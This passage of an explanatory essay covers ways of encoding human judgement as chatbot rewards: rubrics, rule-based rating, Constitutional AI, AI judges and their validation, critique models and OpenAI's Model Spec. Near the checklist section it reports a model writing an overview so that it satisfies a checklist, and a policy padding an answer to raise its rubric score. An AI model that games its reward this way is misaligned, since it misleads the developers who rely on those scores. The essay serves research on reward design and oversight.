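| Suggests a step she could reverse | No | Yes | 1 | 2 |
| Encourages her to follow her feelings | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| **Score** | | | A 0.75, B 0.38 | A 0.38, B 0.75 |

The counsellors would agree on which criteria each answer meets, but their weights produce opposite winners. Equal weights give a tie at 0.6, but that tie depends on how the criteria are divided. If the developer had merged the third and fourth into "deals with the practical side", A would win by 0.75 to 0.5. The cautious counsellor might want to deduct points for the last criterion, because in that counsellor's view encouraging her to follow her feelings is answer A's main fault.

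The rubric is still more informative than a single vote because it shows that the counsellors agree about what the answers contain but disagree about what matters. Others can inspect and debate its weights. Narrow questions can also raise agreement, as they probably did when clinicians used a 30-item form to test chatbots' responses to suicide risk. But they don't fully separate one judgement from another. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers reported more factual errors in answers that were merely off topic.

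### Rules judged one at a time

In 2022, the AI laboratory DeepMind used narrow human judgements to train a chatbot called Sparrow, as Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. The researchers wrote 23 rules, including ones against giving harmful advice and claiming to be a person. Raters still compared answers in the usual way. In separate conversations, they received one rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and judged whether it had. The researchers trained one kind of reward model on the comparisons and another to estimate the chance that an answer broke a given rule. They then used both kinds to train Sparrow with reinforcement learning.

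Sparrow broke a rule 8% of the time when raters tried to make it do so. The dialogue model DeepMind started from broke rules about three times as often.

A rater who marks a violation also tells the developer what went wrong, which a rater who only picks the better answer does not. But if answers A and B both obey all 23 rules, the choice between them would again depend on ordinary comparisons.

### Principles applied by a model

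Collecting judgements rule by rule takes a lot of human work. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model do much of it. A chatbot answered harmful requests, wrote a critique of each answer based on a written principle, and then revised the answer. The researchers fine-tuned a model on the revisions and used it to produce pairs of answers to new requests. A language model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle drawn at random from a list of 16, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices.

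The second stage is reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model's choices replace those of human raters. Anthropic used AI choices only for harmlessness and kept human comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained entirely on human comparisons. It also more often explained its objections instead of avoiding the question.

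Drawing principles at random gives each one the same weight. If three principles on a list recommended caution about big decisions and one recommended respect for personal choice, the choice between A and B would be based on caution three times as often as on personal choice, whether or not the developer intended that.

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). For helpful dialogue, raters preferred the policy trained on AI feedback (RLAIF) to a supervised model 63% of the time, and the policy trained on human feedback (RLHF) to the same model 64% of the time. In a test of harmlessness, the RLAIF policy gave harmless answers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the RLHF policy. AI feedback may have done better on harmlessness because harmful answers are easier to describe in advance than good ones.

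### Rubrics for individual questions

General principles leave out most of what matters in a particular conversation. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, has a separate rubric for each of its 5,000 conversations about health. A group of 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries wrote the 48,562 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the sum of their points divided by the highest possible total. If a rubric has criteria worth 5, 3 and −4, an answer that meets the first and the last scores (5 − 4)/(5 + 3), or 1/8.

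OpenAI also chose 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as advising emergency care when someone needs it, and used each one only where several physicians agreed that it fitted. Physicians then judged whether answers met these criteria, and sometimes disagreed about the same criterion. In five of the seven themes, GPT-4.1's verdicts matched the physicians' better than the average physician's did. Most of the other criteria were not checked by several physicians, so an individual doctor's priorities may have shaped some of the rubrics.

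Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics of this kind to train a model. They gave a language model a reference answer to each question and had it write 7 to 20 criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or pitfalls. For a question about a patient with dangerously acidic blood, one essential criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then marked the answers in one of two ways. In the explicit version, it checked each criterion separately, and the reward was

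r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the weight of the criterion, from 0.3 for optional to 1 for essential. With a single criterion, "the final answer is correct", this is the ordinary verifiable reward. In the implicit version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave the answer one mark from 1 to 10.

The implicit version worked best overall. But for the bereaved user's question, it would again hide the counsellors' dispute, because the judge would weigh comfort against money without showing how.

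In one experiment, the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on some of HealthBench's questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| AI judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| AI judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
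| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

About two thirds of the gain between the first row and the last came from showing the judge a reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpassed the reference answer alone, but the difference is 0.3 points. Rubrics seem to help most when their author already knows what a good answer contains, and there is no reference answer for whether the bereaved user should resign. In a related test, weighting the criteria with labels such as "essential" and "important" did not raise the score, which was 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them.

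When the training questions came from other medical sources, the best rubric method scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than training with a judge that had no rubric. GPT-4o-mini both set the training rewards and graded HealthBench, so part of the gain may reflect this judge's biases. But relative accuracy also rose by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test whose scores don't depend on those biases.

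None of these rival methods used a reward model fitted to preference comparisons. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares such reward models with checklist training, which uses a separate list of requirements for each instruction. Checklist training was the only method that improved a 7-billion-parameter model on all five benchmarks tested. The gains included 4 points on FollowBench and 6 on InFoBench, which both test how well a model follows detailed instructions, and 3 points in win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. These gains are modest, and instructions such as "use fewer than 200 words" suit checklists well.

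The method's developers say a good checklist item is objective and covers only one aspect of quality. They especially wanted to avoid false passes, which often do more damage in reinforcement learning than false failures. In early experiments, their model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, apparently because an overview could satisfy the checklist.

The same thing could happen with the bereaved user's rubric. If a policy added "Do think about money" to answer A, the answer would meet the third criterion. Under the cautious counsellor's weights, A's score would rise from 0.38 to 0.75, equal to B's, although the extra sentence would hardly help her.

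Developers can also combine rubrics with automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a 2026 experiment that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubric rewards for open-ended ones. Using both worked better than using either alone. The survey also covers rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a check of the final answer would miss.

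### What experts say and how they score

Rubrics depend on experts being able to put their standards into words. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (May 2026), Lin, Hirota and colleagues tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals generated from patents. The scores covered six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. The researchers asked the experts to describe how they scored, then tried to make a language model reproduce each expert's scores.

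The researchers used model editing, which makes targeted changes to a model's weights and is mostly used to correct facts. When the edits included only an expert's background, the model's score matched the expert's exactly 29% of the time on average. Adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, raised it for one and left it unchanged for the other, bringing the average down to 26%. Also adding the experts' explanations of example scores lowered it to 24%.

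The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so some of the criteria may be later justifications. The model had only 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might make better use of the same text. For six of the seven experts, the reported drop could amount to three or fewer scores in the test set. The result is therefore stronger evidence that stated criteria failed to help this method than that they do harm.

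A more basic difficulty is that the experts' own scores changed over time. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. That 37.5% could be as few as three scores out of eight, so the figures give only a rough idea of how much experts change their minds.

Accuracy also varied with the quality being assessed, averaging 36% for technical validity and only 4% for innovativeness across experts and editing steps. Lin and colleagues suggest that most of the evidence for technical validity is in the proposal's text, whereas innovativeness depends on outside knowledge and values. In the bereaved user's rubric, "raises what she would live on" is easy to check in the text, but "gives advice that suits someone in her position" is not.

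These results are compatible with the gains from medical rubrics, because Lin and colleagues' experts described general standards for scoring any proposal, while a HealthBench rubric lists what an answer to one question should contain. Gunjal and colleagues also found that a fixed list of generic criteria worked poorly as a training reward, because it missed what each question required.

### When an AI judge can replace a rater

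Most of these methods need a language model to apply the criteria. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether such a model can replace human raters. The test requires at least three human raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and compares that person with the AI judge, according to how well each agrees with the remaining raters. Suppose three counsellors choose B, B and A, and the judge chooses B. The judge does better than the counsellor who chose A, because the other two both chose B. It ties with each of the others. Let ρ_AI be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the rater, and ρ_human the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. The judge beats that rater if

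ρ_AI > ρ_human − ε

by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of an AI judge, and Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

On nine of ten data sets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of conversations with chatbots, the task most like preference rating. The experts agreed with each other on only 66% of these pairs and each judged about 80, so the failure may be partly due to a shortage of data.

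Another data set had experts' ratings of the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, and every model passed on sensitivity. But all of them failed on four of the ten aspects, and the difficult aspects often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A judge that passes overall could therefore still be unreliable on the quality on which two answers differ.

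These models date from 2024. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, with a method that doesn't need the same people to rate every item. It replaces one of three human ratings of each item with the AI judge's and measures the change in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters. By default, the test allows disagreement (1 − alpha) to grow by a tenth. On MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, alpha among people was 0.28, so it could fall by up to 0.1 × (1 − 0.28) = 0.07. With Gemini 3.1 Pro in place of one person, alpha rose to 0.33.

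Results were much worse on other tasks. Models passed in 35% of the 201 combinations of model and data set, or 47% when each model used its best prompt. No model passed on a set of judgements about persuasion, where Gemini 3.1 Pro lowered alpha from 0.31 to 0.06. So a developer who has checked a judge on one kind of question can't assume it will work on another.

Passing these tests shows that a judge reproduces the judgments raters share, including any shared mistakes. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, the best possible judge under their test always gives the majority verdict. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that followed the larger of two groups usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. If 55% of counsellors preferred answer A, a judge that always picked A could pass while giving no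 weight to the other 45%. Omar and colleagues recommend testing a judge against each group separately when the minority's view matters.

AI judges also have biases that the human raters may not share. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of similar answers in both orders, and it picked the same winner only about 65% of the time. A simple remedy is to swap the order and discard inconsistent verdicts. A bias toward bold text or long answers is harder to remove, because it favors the same answer in either order.

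A judge might also favour answers that resemble its own. If the judge and the chatbot come from the same family of models and the judge overrates their shared style, the chatbot can get more reward by keeping that style than by learning from a better human answer. Checking the judge only against other models from the same family might not reveal this bias.

On some tasks, models still have something to learn from people. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published results for six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, as Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* An earlier report on the project, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), lists graphic design and planning research among the tasks. The leading models at that time scored 65% on average. These tasks are unlike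 advice on grief, so the results don't show how far models fall short in giving such advice.

### Critiques that help raters find flaws

A language model can also point out flaws in an answer and leave the judgment to a human rater. For answer A, it might write, "This recommends leaving without asking whether she has savings." The rater can check that claim in seconds and decide how much it matters.

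Suppose, as before, that raters who notice a flaw pick the sound answer and the rest choose at random. If a critique raised the chance of noticing a hard-to-see flaw from 10% to 50%, the share of raters who picked the sound answer would rise from 55% to 75%, and the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores would grow from 0.20 to 1.10. The ratings would then train the reward model to favour the sound answer much more strongly, without the developer hiring anyone new.

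In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries that answered questions about a text. Raters who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws than raters who worked alone. The critiques also helped with summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead. But the models could detect some flaws that they failed to describe in a critique, so a lack of criticism is not good evidence that an answer is sound.

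Two years later, McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a model to critique code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), they report that people preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring errors. The model also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, though most of that data was unrelated to code.

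The critic sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject a good answer. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, if they can check the criticism.

Critiques of summaries and code are fairly easy to check, because the rater can reread the source or run the program. Some criticisms of answer A are equally easy to check, such as its failure to ask about savings. But a critique might also claim that her wish to resign will probably pass, and a lay rater could not tell whether this was well founded or made up. The rater might then defer to a confident critic, much as Wen and colleagues' readers accepted confident wrong answers. Evidence about what bereaved people later thought of such decisions would help the rater more than a longer argument.

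Critiques also leave the rater to decide how much each fault matters. Two counsellors could accept every criticism of both answers and still disagree about which faults are worse.

### Judgement where instructions run out

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The new version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI also retired much of the detailed style guidance.

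The revision kept rules, including an order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and added guidance on how to use earlier conversations and other context. Zvi Mowshowitz compares it in detail with the previous version in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), and finds the firmest prohibitions unchanged and the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI evidently still considers fixed rules useful where it wants a firm limit, and relies more on judgement elsewhere.

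Mowshowitz quotes a warning, directly relevant to the bereaved user's question, against a model that follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". The same passage cautions against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because that would replace the person's judgement with its own. The recommended course is to raise information or consequences that the user may have overlooked and help her reflect, without treating a guess about her eventual decision as one she has already made. Answer B's question about money fits this recommendation better than answer A's advice to trust her heart. An answer that gave more comfort and then asked the same question might fit better still.

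Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases, because several reasons all support the same obvious answer. In those cases, if raters or an AI judge have to decide whether an answer "supports human agency", they will face the same dispute as the two counsellors, with a broader phrase to interpret. One rater could say that answer A respects her freedom to leave, and another that it withholds what she needs to choose freely.

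The revision is OpenAI's decision about its own products, not an experiment comparing rules with judgement. OpenAI explains why it wants models to go beyond specific instructions. A fair test would train otherwise identical chatbots on the old and new guidance and have people compare their answers to questions neither version covers.
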